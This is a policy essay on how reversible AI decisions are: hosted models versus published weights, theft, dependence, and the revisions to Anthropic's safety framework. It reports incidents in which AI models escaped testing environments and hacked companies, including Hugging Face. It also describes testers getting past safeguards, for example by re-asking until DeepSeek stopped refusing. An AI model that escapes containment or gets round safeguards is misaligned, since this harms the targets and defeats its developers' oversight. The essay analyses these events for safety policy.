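Suppose a flawed model would do 1 unit of harm a month for two years, or 24 units in total. If monitoring reveals the flaw after two months, and withdrawing the model takes another month and costs the equivalent of 1 unit, the total loss is 4 units, or 17% of the harm the model would have done if left in place. If the flaw takes fifteen months to detect, the share rises to 71%, even though the model is just as easy to withdraw. If customers have also come to rely on the model, so that withdrawal takes six months and costs 5 units, the share exceeds 100%, and the developer would do better to leave the model in place.

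For policy purposes, a step is irreversible when the harm happens before it can be corrected. The speed of the harm therefore matters as much as the speed of the remedy. If an attacker could do all the damage in the first week, a developer that needed a month to notice would prevent none of it, even if it could switch the model off in a minute. The total harm matters too, since 17% of the harm from a pandemic would still be a disaster.

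The table applies this measure to eight kinds of decision or event. The entries are judgements, and the evidence is thinnest for entrenched rules and lapsed institutions.

| Decision or event | When decisive evidence is likely | What undoing it takes | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a hosted model | Days to months, with good monitoring | Hours | Mostly, unless a single misuse could be catastrophic |
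| Publishing weights | Days to years | Nobody can do it | Irreversible |
| Losing weights to a thief | Perhaps never | Nobody can do it | Irreversible |
| Training a more capable model | During training and testing | Deleting the weights or locking them away | Reversible while the model stays contained |
| Coming to depend on a model | Often years | Months for a company, perhaps years for an economy | Less so as use spreads |
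| Delaying a beneficial model | Weeks to months | Days | The delay can end, but the lost benefits are gone |
| Entrenching a rule | Months to years | Weeks for an executive order, much longer for some laws | Depends on who must agree to change it |
| Letting safety staff or institutions lapse | Late, because they would have found the evidence | Probably a year or more | Hard to reverse |

### A model the developer can switch off

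Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

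According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the models were unavailable by that night. On 26 June, some American organisations received approval to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

The withdrawal may well have been a mistake. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it also reports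 that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Whoever was right, the episode is good evidence that a company can withdraw a hosted model and later restore it. If the danger was real, the company ended access within hours. If it was not, most users lost access for less than three weeks and could still use Anthropic's older models in the meantime. The restored model was slightly less useful, because the new filter that blocks Amazon's technique also flags more of the harmless requests made during routine coding.

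But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have rebuilt their work around it. A withdrawal after two years would disrupt them far more. Anthropic also objected that if governments recalled every model with such a narrow flaw, developers could hardly release anything new. Losing 19 days to one mistake does little harm, but if a regulator made the same mistake with every model, those that lead the field for six months would lose about a tenth of their useful life.

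A developer cannot take back what a model has already produced. Closing a user's account does not delete a working exploit that the user has already obtained. Competitors can also use a model's answers to train their own models. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party stated that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do this to American models, on a large enough scale to replicate the models' capabilities. If a developer hosts a model for a long time, some of the model's ability can therefore end up in weights that the developer does not control.

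Monitoring reduces these risks by providing evidence sooner. Anthropic required Fable 5's customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, although it says this hurt its relations with them. Without such records, the developer might not learn that it should switch the model off, even if it could do so quickly.

### Weights that anyone can download

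Developers who publish a model's weights lose most of their ability to monitor it. They also permanently lose the ability to withdraw the model, control who uses it or repair its safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. The safeguards that remain are weak. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. According to the House committees, stripping the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

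The harm can also happen quickly. The committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in September and October 2026. Public reports said the attacker had used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a private copy, nobody could have cut off access even after identifying the model.

Since the publisher can do nothing after release, it has to take precautions beforehand. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot took some precautions by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for its predecessor, K3.

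Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models could do. In Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already open, scored 85.7%, and the reduction took K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it, though the reduction looks small compared with K3. This is a sensible standard for an irreversible release, because attackers gain little from a new model that is no better for their purposes than one they already have. Moonshot's case would be more convincing if someone else had run the test and if the company had shown how easily a user could train the missing skills back in.

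Moonshot also left a short gap between offering hosted access and releasing the weights. On 23 October, its Kimi blog announced that K3.1 Pro was available on the company's own service and that the weights would follow by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that they had. There was a similar gap with K3, which appeared on 16 July with its weights due by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation of the hosted model, written while the weights were still due.

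A twelve-day gap is long enough for testers who know what they are looking for, but much too short to rely on dangers emerging through use. If a year of hosted use had an 80% chance of revealing a danger, spread evenly over the year, twelve days would have only about a 3% chance.

Permanence also has advantages. AISI notes that open models give users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue, and that they allow private use and some kinds of safety research. Fable 5's customers lost their model on a Friday evening because of a dispute they had no part in. A company running its own copy could not have lost it this way. Publishing weights prevents anyone from correcting a bad release, but it also prevents a government or supplier from taking away a good one.

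Withholding weights usually gains limited time. The leading open models the institute tested performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute warned that this did not show whether open models would match the unusually large advance that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. The House committees report that by September an American developer had found a Chinese open model that could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months is little time to repair the world's software, and defenders have that time only if developers of the strongest models don't publish the weights immediately.

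### Theft and training

A thief can keep stolen model weights for as long as anyone can keep published ones. Fewer people will have the stolen model, at least at first, but the thief has a strong reason to hide the theft, so the developer may never get the evidence it needs to respond. Theft therefore scores badly on both parts of the measure.

A developer can make its model harder to steal but cannot rule out theft. A RAND Corporation report cited by Anthropic found that it is "currently not possible" to meet the security standard that would stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Any developer that trains a model worth stealing therefore accepts some risk of an irreversible loss, even if it never intends to release the model.

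Training is in some respects easier to reverse than it looks. A developer can test the model at intervals, stop the run halfway and delete the weights if it dislikes the results. Training itself produces the evidence for these decisions, often before anyone outside the company has used the model. On this view, release is the dangerous decision, and a rule about training is needed only to guard against theft of the weights.

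Events in July 2026 weakened that view. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed days later that its models had carried out the attack, and that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the OpenAI systems had broken out of a testing environment.

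A model can do harm outside the company before its developer decides to release it. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, which suggests that developers cannot count on being the first to report an attack. Both companies could still shut their models down, and the known damage was limited. A more capable model that copied itself to other computers might be impossible to shut down. Training is reversible only while containment works, so the developer has to establish that it works before training a model able to defeat it.

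### Dependence that builds up gradually

An economy comes to depend on an AI model gradually, as companies add it to one product after another, and each addition seems easy to reverse. Suppose that replacing the model in a product takes two months and that a company has enough engineers to work on two products at once. When evidence prompts the company to replace the model everywhere, the work will take two months if the model is in two products, but twenty months if it is in twenty.

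House committees are worried about American companies adopting Chinese open models. Their investigation found that the companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The committees compare the models to network equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and years later the government had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

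Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the committees' warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, the chairmen give those figures for the general pattern that Huawei's equipment followed. They write that replacing the many versions derived from an original AI model can take months of work, and that tracing them is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. Removal could take months for a single company and years for a whole economy, but the longer estimate rests on an analogy with equipment that may not hold. Engineers can change a model without physically removing equipment, and Anthropic's customers could switch to an older model on the night they lost Fable 5.

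The committees also fear that Chinese suppliers will exploit the dependence, for example by demanding new commercial terms or restricting access to their best models. A company that has already downloaded a model can in practice keep running it, so this threat mostly concerns future versions. Hidden flaws are a more serious problem. If evaluators discovered one in a widely used model, companies would first have to find out which of their products contained it.

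Companies can avoid much of this cost while continuing to use the models. Smalley lists among the committees' recommendations an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product, which would shorten the search. A company could also keep a second model ready and practise switching to it. Many will not take these steps unless they are made to, since a manager who skips them saves money this year and leaves the cost of replacement to someone else. Smalley quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert who expects companies and utilities to neglect security to lower their initial costs.

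### Rules and the people who apply them

A government can reverse a rule faster than it can reverse a dependence, if few people have to agree. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days because the administration that imposed them could also lift them. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever its leaders choose, as Anthropic did in February 2026, before its models reached the levels at which the old policy's requirements looked hardest to meet. A statute with determined defenders can stay in force for many years after the evidence stops supporting it, and correcting a treaty may require the consent of a rival that benefits from the mistake. Even after a repeal, companies cannot recover what they spent on compliance.

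Safety staff and testing institutions are slow to replace. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. It could do this quickly because it already employed them. CAISI could likewise test the revised safeguards within weeks, after nearly two years of joint work between government testers and the company. If either group had disbanded the year before, the 19-day suspension would probably have lasted much longer.

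Losing such people also delays the discovery of other mistakes. In the example of the flawed model, an experienced monitoring team might find the problem after two months and a neglected one after fifteen. That delay would raise the unavoidable share of the harm from 17% to 71%. The company would see the savings at once, and the cut could look harmless because no one had reported a problem yet.

### The victims of delay

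Someone might object that every act is irreversible in some sense. Nobody can get back the three weeks in June without Fable 5, and if a delayed model would have helped doctors find a treatment, some patients who could have lived will have died. Their deaths are as final as those from a cyberattack on a hospital. A policy that counted only deaths caused by releasing a model would be indefensible, but policymakers could easily adopt one by accident, because the victims of a release are usually easier to identify than the people a delay failed to save.

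The measure counts both kinds of victim equally. It also accounts for how long the losses would continue if the decision proves wrong. Suppose a medical model would save 100 lives a month if it is safe, but cause a net 200 deaths a month if it has a hidden flaw. The chance of a flaw is 10%, and a three-month test would show whether it has one. Waiting for the test means an expected loss of 270 lives (0.9 × 300). Releasing the model now means an expected loss of 20 lives (0.1 × 200) for each month that a flawed model would stay in use.

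Waiting is therefore better only if a flawed model would stay in use for more than thirteen and a half months. If the developer hosts the model and would find the flaw and withdraw the model within four months, releasing now would lead to 80 expected deaths and waiting would lead to 270, so the developer should release it. If the developer published the weights and people used them for five years, releasing now would lead to 1,200 expected deaths, compared with the same 270 from waiting, so the developer should wait.

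When the test takes three months, the best plan is to host the model during the test and publish the weights only if it passes. Even if nobody noticed the flaw before the test ended, the expected death toll would be 60. If the test took fourteen months, waiting would lead to 1,260 deaths, and even publishing the weights immediately would be better than waiting.

Some delays are irreversible by this measure, because the need for the model passes. A vaccine design that arrives after an epidemic is of little use to the people who caught the disease. Cyber defence has a similar deadline. If defenders have four to seven months before attackers can download models with comparable abilities, Anthropic's partners lost roughly 7% to 12% of that time in the two weeks in June when they were without Mythos 5, to the extent that older models could not do the same work.

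### When to lock in a prohibition

To lock in a prohibition is to forbid a step and deny the later decision-maker the power to lift the ban alone. This is a strong measure, and it is justified when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody could undo a wrong permission before most of the harm was done.
2. Somebody could undo a wrong refusal, at a tolerable loss.
3. The later decision-maker is likely to be biased towards permission.
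4. Outsiders can check the evidence that would justify lifting the ban.

If a mistaken decision to allow a step could be undone, it would be enough to allow the step and watch closely. If a mistaken refusal could not be reversed, a ban could also cause a permanent loss. An unbiased decision-maker would refuse whenever refusal was right, so a ban would only get in the way. And if outsiders could not check the evidence for lifting the ban, it would either last forever or end whenever the person it was meant to restrain said it should.

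**Publishing the weights of a model that is much better at hacking than any public model** meets all four conditions. Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer that waits can still publish them later and can host the model in the meantime. Publishing gains the developer customers, while other people bear most of the damage. Government testers have shown that they can examine a hosted model before its weights are due to be published. A ban on publishing the weights could end when independent tests found that models already in circulation were about as capable, because it would then protect hardly anybody. That condition would let one careless publisher end the ban for everyone, and a national law would not reach foreign developers. Both problems limit how long the ban can delay publication, but neither makes the ban harder to reverse.

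A rule against training a far more capable model without adequate protection against theft and escape is justified if it covers all the leading developers and sets a standard they can meet. The theft of a model's weights can't be undone, while a developer can start a postponed run as soon as its security is ready. Managers in a race have reason to regard their own security as good enough, but inspectors can check it by trying to break in. A ban that required the highest standard RAND describes would have no foreseeable end, because nobody can meet that standard yet. A single company's promise to stop is also harder to justify, since a rival might use the delay to gain a lead that the company could not close.

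**Offering a hosted model after someone has found a way round its safeguards.** A lasting ban fails the test because the developer can end access within hours, so regulators can allow the model back and suspend it again if they find something worse. The evidence is also hard to judge from outside, because the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious such a flaw is. Anthropic is drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

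If a hosted model could help one user start a pandemic, no suspension of access would come in time. For a model like Fable 5, a regulator needs the power to suspend access quickly and a published standard for restoring it. In June the government had that power, but its letter to Anthropic did not detail the danger the company was supposed to remove.

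## What developers' safety frameworks show about learning and weakening

A company that forbids itself a dangerous step can usually lift the ban later. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training or deploying models if its safeguards fell behind. The company says experience showed that the pledge was badly designed. Critics say it dropped the pledge just as keeping it was about to become expensive. Anthropic's safety policy went through nine versions in less than three years, and these provide a fair amount of evidence about which explanation fits better.

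### The pause commitment and what replaced it

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the announcement of the October 2024 version, had called this the company's "core commitment".

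By 2025 Anthropic's policy matched dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic had to apply its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which covers misuse and theft of the weights by non-state attackers. The company expected to need a fourth level, which it had mostly not defined, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research.

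Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. This if-then commitment worked as intended in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models gave little help with biological and chemical weapons, and so activated ASL-3 without proof that the danger was high.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations to the industry, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

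| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards are not ready? | No training or deployment, unless interim measures make the risk acceptable | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| What happens if tests leave doubt about a threshold? | The company acts as if the model has crossed it | The company explains its evidence and its decision |
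| What security does a model need if it greatly speeds up AI research? | At least enough to stop theft by states | The company pursues ambitious security research and recommends roughly the old standard to the industry |
| What does the company publish? | Key material from its assessments | A risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

An appendix on competitors sets out the two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similarly strong case. It will then match their precautions, delaying if necessary.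 If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

The appendix therefore requires no delay when several companies are close together and some of them are careless, which is the case Anthropic was most worried about. Doubt about rivals now removes the duty to delay, whereas doubt about a model triggered safeguards under the old policy. If Anthropic were 90% sure of each of four competitors, and its doubts about them were unrelated, it would be only 66% sure of all four, which is not strong evidence.

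By July 2026, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That sentence describes how the company expects to use its discretion but does not limit that discretion.

### What the company says it learned

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He credits the old policy with the company's filters against weapons misuse. The filters needed work from many teams with other priorities, and a public standard gave those teams a reason to cooperate. He is unsure whether the filters justified the effort, but he doubts the company would have achieved them without the policy.

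The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky worries that this drew attention away from many smaller and duller improvements. He concludes that targets motivate people best when they are ambitious but within reach.

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building a system that could find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. This early result shows that such goals can produce effort, but because Anthropic chose the goal and graded its own work, it does not show that they are demanding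 enough.

Anthropic and Karnofsky together give four reasons for replacing the old commitments. The first is that the thresholds were ambiguous. Karnofsky had imagined that a model would cross a recognisable line, early enough to prevent a disaster but late enough to persuade governments to act. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. Better studies did not settle the matter, because newer models had appeared by the time the large biology trial finished. Karnofsky now expects a long period when developers can neither show that their models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous.

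The second reason is that Anthropic found governments slow to act on safety and more concerned with competitiveness and economic growth. It had hoped they would see the dangers by the time models reached the higher thresholds. Karnofsky considers this old news and not the main cause of the revision. The third reason is that one company could not put the higher safeguards in place in time. In early 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing the business almost as much.

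These difficulties led to the fourth. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down alone, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he did not want it to keep working under that pressure.

A severe rule can discourage honest findings. Suppose a company would lose 25 units if outsiders later found that it had missed a crossing. If declaring a crossing triggers a halt that costs it 20, the company will declare one only when it thinks a crossing is more than 80% likely. If declaring one only requires a report that costs 2, it will do so when it thinks a crossing is more than 8% likely. The milder rule produces many more declarations, though each one achieves less. Which rule protects the public better depends on how much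 a halt would achieve and on whether anyone outside the company can check its findings.

The company could have learned some of this earlier, so new evidence cannot explain the whole change. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it believed the required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. But Karnofsky had already begun pushing for the revision that February, and he writes that when he first promoted such policies he thought it impossible to secure model weights against states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He had expected that companies would object to unachievable standards or that a solution would turn up.

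### The critics' case and Karnofsky's replies

The most basic objection is that a promise was never a commitment if its maker could revise it at will. The old text stated when Anthropic would pause, but critics argue that it left out the most important condition, that the company's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. If they did not, they could change the text.

Karnofsky replies that the policy was hard to change. Revising it took about a year of effort, and he wants some resistance to such changes, though less than he met. This is a fair answer to the claim that the old policy had no force. In the theory's terms, the commitment made some later choices harder without ruling them out. But the people bound by the policy controlled how hard it was to change. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting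 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors but cannot veto the changes.

Critics also say that people relied on the promise. Employees had told one commenter to hold the company to its policy, and another critic says people chose careers because of it. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and that the claims about reliance are probably partly true. But he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it. The amount of harm is therefore uncertain, but it wasn't necessarily small, since someone who took a job because of the policy would have little reason to document it.

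Another complaint is about the kind of change Anthropic made. Readers expected the company to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned, but many saw the promise to pause as the point of the policy. Karnofsky answers that he always expected a new way of managing risk to change beyond recognition, as other projects of his had. He adds that METR's original proposal let a developer continue if others were rushing ahead and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation.

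The escape clause supports Karnofsky less than it first seems to. A developer using it was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic removed the general commitment before it might have had to say this. Karnofsky thought such an announcement would have failed, because without convincing evidence of danger the company would have looked alarmist and other developers would have learned that they could drop their promises without consequence. He also thought a last-minute change would send a worse signal than an earlier one made on principle.

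The new policy keeps part of the old requirement. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, its risk report must compare the company's precautions with theirs and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

Some critics accept that the company would achieve little by pausing alone, but they blame it for treating political support as something it could not influence. They wanted its leaders to say publicly that a general pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky points to the industry recommendations and the plans for outside review as ways of building that support. The disagreement is partly about tactics and cannot be settled by reading the policy.

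### A test for telling learning from weakening

A company that revises its rules because it is learning is likely to find some too strict and others too lax, and should be able to say what evidence changed its mind. If it is giving in to commercial pressure, most changes would probably loosen the rules, often without explanation and shortly before launches. The theory of bias predicts the second pattern, because later managers want to go further than the original planners did, whatever the evidence.

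Anthropic publishes a history of its policy, so a rough version of this test is possible. The table includes only a selection of entries, and the direction given for each is a judgement.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extends the interval between tests from three months to six | Looser |
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research | Tighter |
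| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
| February 2026 | Replaces the unilateral pause with recommendations to the industry | Looser |
| February 2026 | Requires regular risk reports | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside review and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
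| By July 2026 | Promises unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all with regular clearance | Looser |

Some changes tighten the framework and others loosen it, as one would expect if the company were learning. In 2024 and early 2025, the company added thresholds that would require stronger safeguards. The 2026 entries instead add rules about what it must disclose and who may check it, and their largest loosening is to the conditions under which it would stop. Disclosing is easier for a company than stopping, so one would also expect this pattern from a biased company that wanted to look careful.

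The reasons given for changing the frameworks vary in quality. Anthropic gave a specific reason that anyone can judge for extending its testing interval, which was that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. It also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late. The May 2025 change is harder to defend as learning, because Anthropic called it minor but made it in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Karnofsky thinks that protecting weights from employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

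He may be right, but a safeguard can be difficult and still necessary. Evidence of difficulty justifies going ahead without the safeguard only if that is still better than waiting, which it may be for a company whose rivals will not wait. The kind of evidence behind a change still matters. Most of the explanation for version 3.0 concerns difficulty, rivals and politics, and little of it is based on evidence that the dangers were smaller than expected.

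Because AI companies release models so often, the timing of a revision is weak evidence that a company weakened its framework to allow a launch. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The timing could be a coincidence. If a company launches a major model every two months, a revision on a random date has a 23% chance of falling in the two weeks before a launch and a 50% chance of falling in the month before. An outsider would need many revisions, or evidence directly linking a change to a model it allowed, to draw a firm conclusion.

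It can be hard to judge even whether a change tightens or loosens a policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In a change Anthropic described as a clarification, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead measures that doubling against the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. If that rate had risen to one and a half times the 2018–2024 rate, the old wording would apply at twice the 2018–2024 rate and the new wording only at three times. But the new wording also lets the company act on progress it expects and has not yet observed, which could make the threshold apply sooner.

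### What the counts of revisions show

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) applied a more systematic version of this test to the whole industry. Zhu collected the public versions of safety frameworks from the twelve developers that published them after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven had revised theirs. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, recording whether each remained, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new.

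Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firmly it bound them, what they had to disclose or what would follow. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. The eight revisions that came with an explanation contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. The explanations made clear what had changed and in which direction for 36% of these, covered about 34% only in general terms, and omitted the other 30%.

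Companies were also less likely to identify weakened commitments than strengthened ones when explaining their revisions. They left 70% of weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones, and the share was higher for weakened commitments in seven of the eight revisions. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" and the reference period from its description of dangerously fast AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

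Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was among the most one-sided revisions. Zhu counted 56 weakened, removed or relocated commitments, 4 strengthened ones and 26 additions. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons with most of its revisions since 2025, but not with this one, the largest. The company discussed the loss of its commitment to pause unilaterally in a long explanation, but did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

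These numbers fit the bias prediction better than the learning prediction, but several features of the count exaggerate the contrast. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the weakened share would fall from 75% to just under half. Zhu also classifies changes that strengthen a commitment in some ways and weaken it in others as weakenings, though leaving those out lowers the share only to 70%. Finally, the count treats all commitments equally, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as dropping a promise about the format of a report.

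Versions of Anthropic's Claude did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, and no human coded the texts independently of Zhu. The models agreed well on whether and how commitments had changed, but less well on whether a company had announced a change. The finding about the direction of changes is therefore more reliable than the exact rates of unannounced changes.

Zhu notes that no theory predicts symmetric revision, and a company could produce the 75% figure even if it could justify every change. Suppose it starts with 100 rules, of which 50 are too strict and 50 too lax. It notices and corrects 30 of the strict rules because they cause daily trouble, but only 10 of the lax ones, which trouble nobody inside the company. Each change is correct, and three quarters of them loosen the rules, but the company is left with 20 rules that are too strict and 40 that are too lax. Here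 the bias affects which mistakes the company looks for, so studying its stated reasons one by one would not reveal it. An outside reviewer assigned to find lax rules could correct the imbalance.

An earlier assessment by Stelling and colleagues, which Zhu calls the most thorough, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores show how good each framework was at one moment, and the assessment also listed the changes between versions for two developers. Stelling and colleagues observed that outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening without a record of changes. Zhu's counts can show whether a framework is becoming weaker and how openly. Neither the scores nor the counts can show why a company changed its framework, or whether a weaker text led it to take more risk.

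### A threshold reached after the rule had changed

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Karnofsky had feared that the old policy would discourage such an announcement. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

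The measurements before this announcement show how ambiguous such a line can be. In August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers in both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The policy gives an illustration in which ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year and doubled progress multiplies it by 81. A factor of 1.97 would multiply it by about 76. No sensible estimate of the danger would differ much between 76 and 81, but under the old policy, crossing a similar line could have required the company to stop.

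The announcement supports Karnofsky's prediction that the company would speak more freely once a finding no longer forced it to halt. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and securities law also gave it strong reasons to disclose such a finding, so the new policy may not be the only reason it did.

Critics can cite the same event. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research required, at minimum, security against theft by states. Less than nine months after removing that requirement, Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold's successor. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy now calls for ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review, but the finding does not oblige it to stop. Some of the forecasts behind the decision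 remain confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came too early or too late.

### Pausing without a promise

Twenty days later Anthropic announced its training delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No rule required either step. Amodei still considers a full halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and its benefits are so large. He argues for going slowly enough to manage the danger.

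Other companies' behaviour in 2026 also shows that developers sometimes stop without having promised to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the Hugging Face attack in July forced OpenAI to pause training. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. OpenAI says it paused again in September after an agent escaped from a training environment.

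These cases count against the strongest argument for binding rules, which is that a company with discretion will always go ahead. They also suggest that the old policy was not the only thing that could make Anthropic stop. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not expect any leading developer to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. The November delay does not contradict him, since it was short and the policy did not cause it.

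Three of the four training pauses followed an incident, and biased managers do the least damage when the evidence is that clear. The November delay is more informative because the company acted without an incident to warn it. But a company's discretion will matter most when the evidence is ambiguous and stopping is expensive. The November delay tested only how the company acts on ambiguous evidence, because a six-week delay with a planned end is relatively inexpensive.

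The delay's direct effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably small. Lifland's estimate, published for the AI Futures Project, is that it postpones that arrival by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The estimate does not measure how much safer the delayed model will be, which is the delay's purpose. If the six weeks produce much better security, they could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would.

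Suppose an outsider thinks commercial pressure on Anthropic is equally likely to be weak or strong. Suppose also that the company would choose a six-week delay with a probability of 60% if the pressure were weak. Even under strong pressure, the probability would be 20%, since the cost is modest and the publicity is good. Seeing one such delay should then raise the outsider's confidence that the pressure is weak from 50% to 75%.

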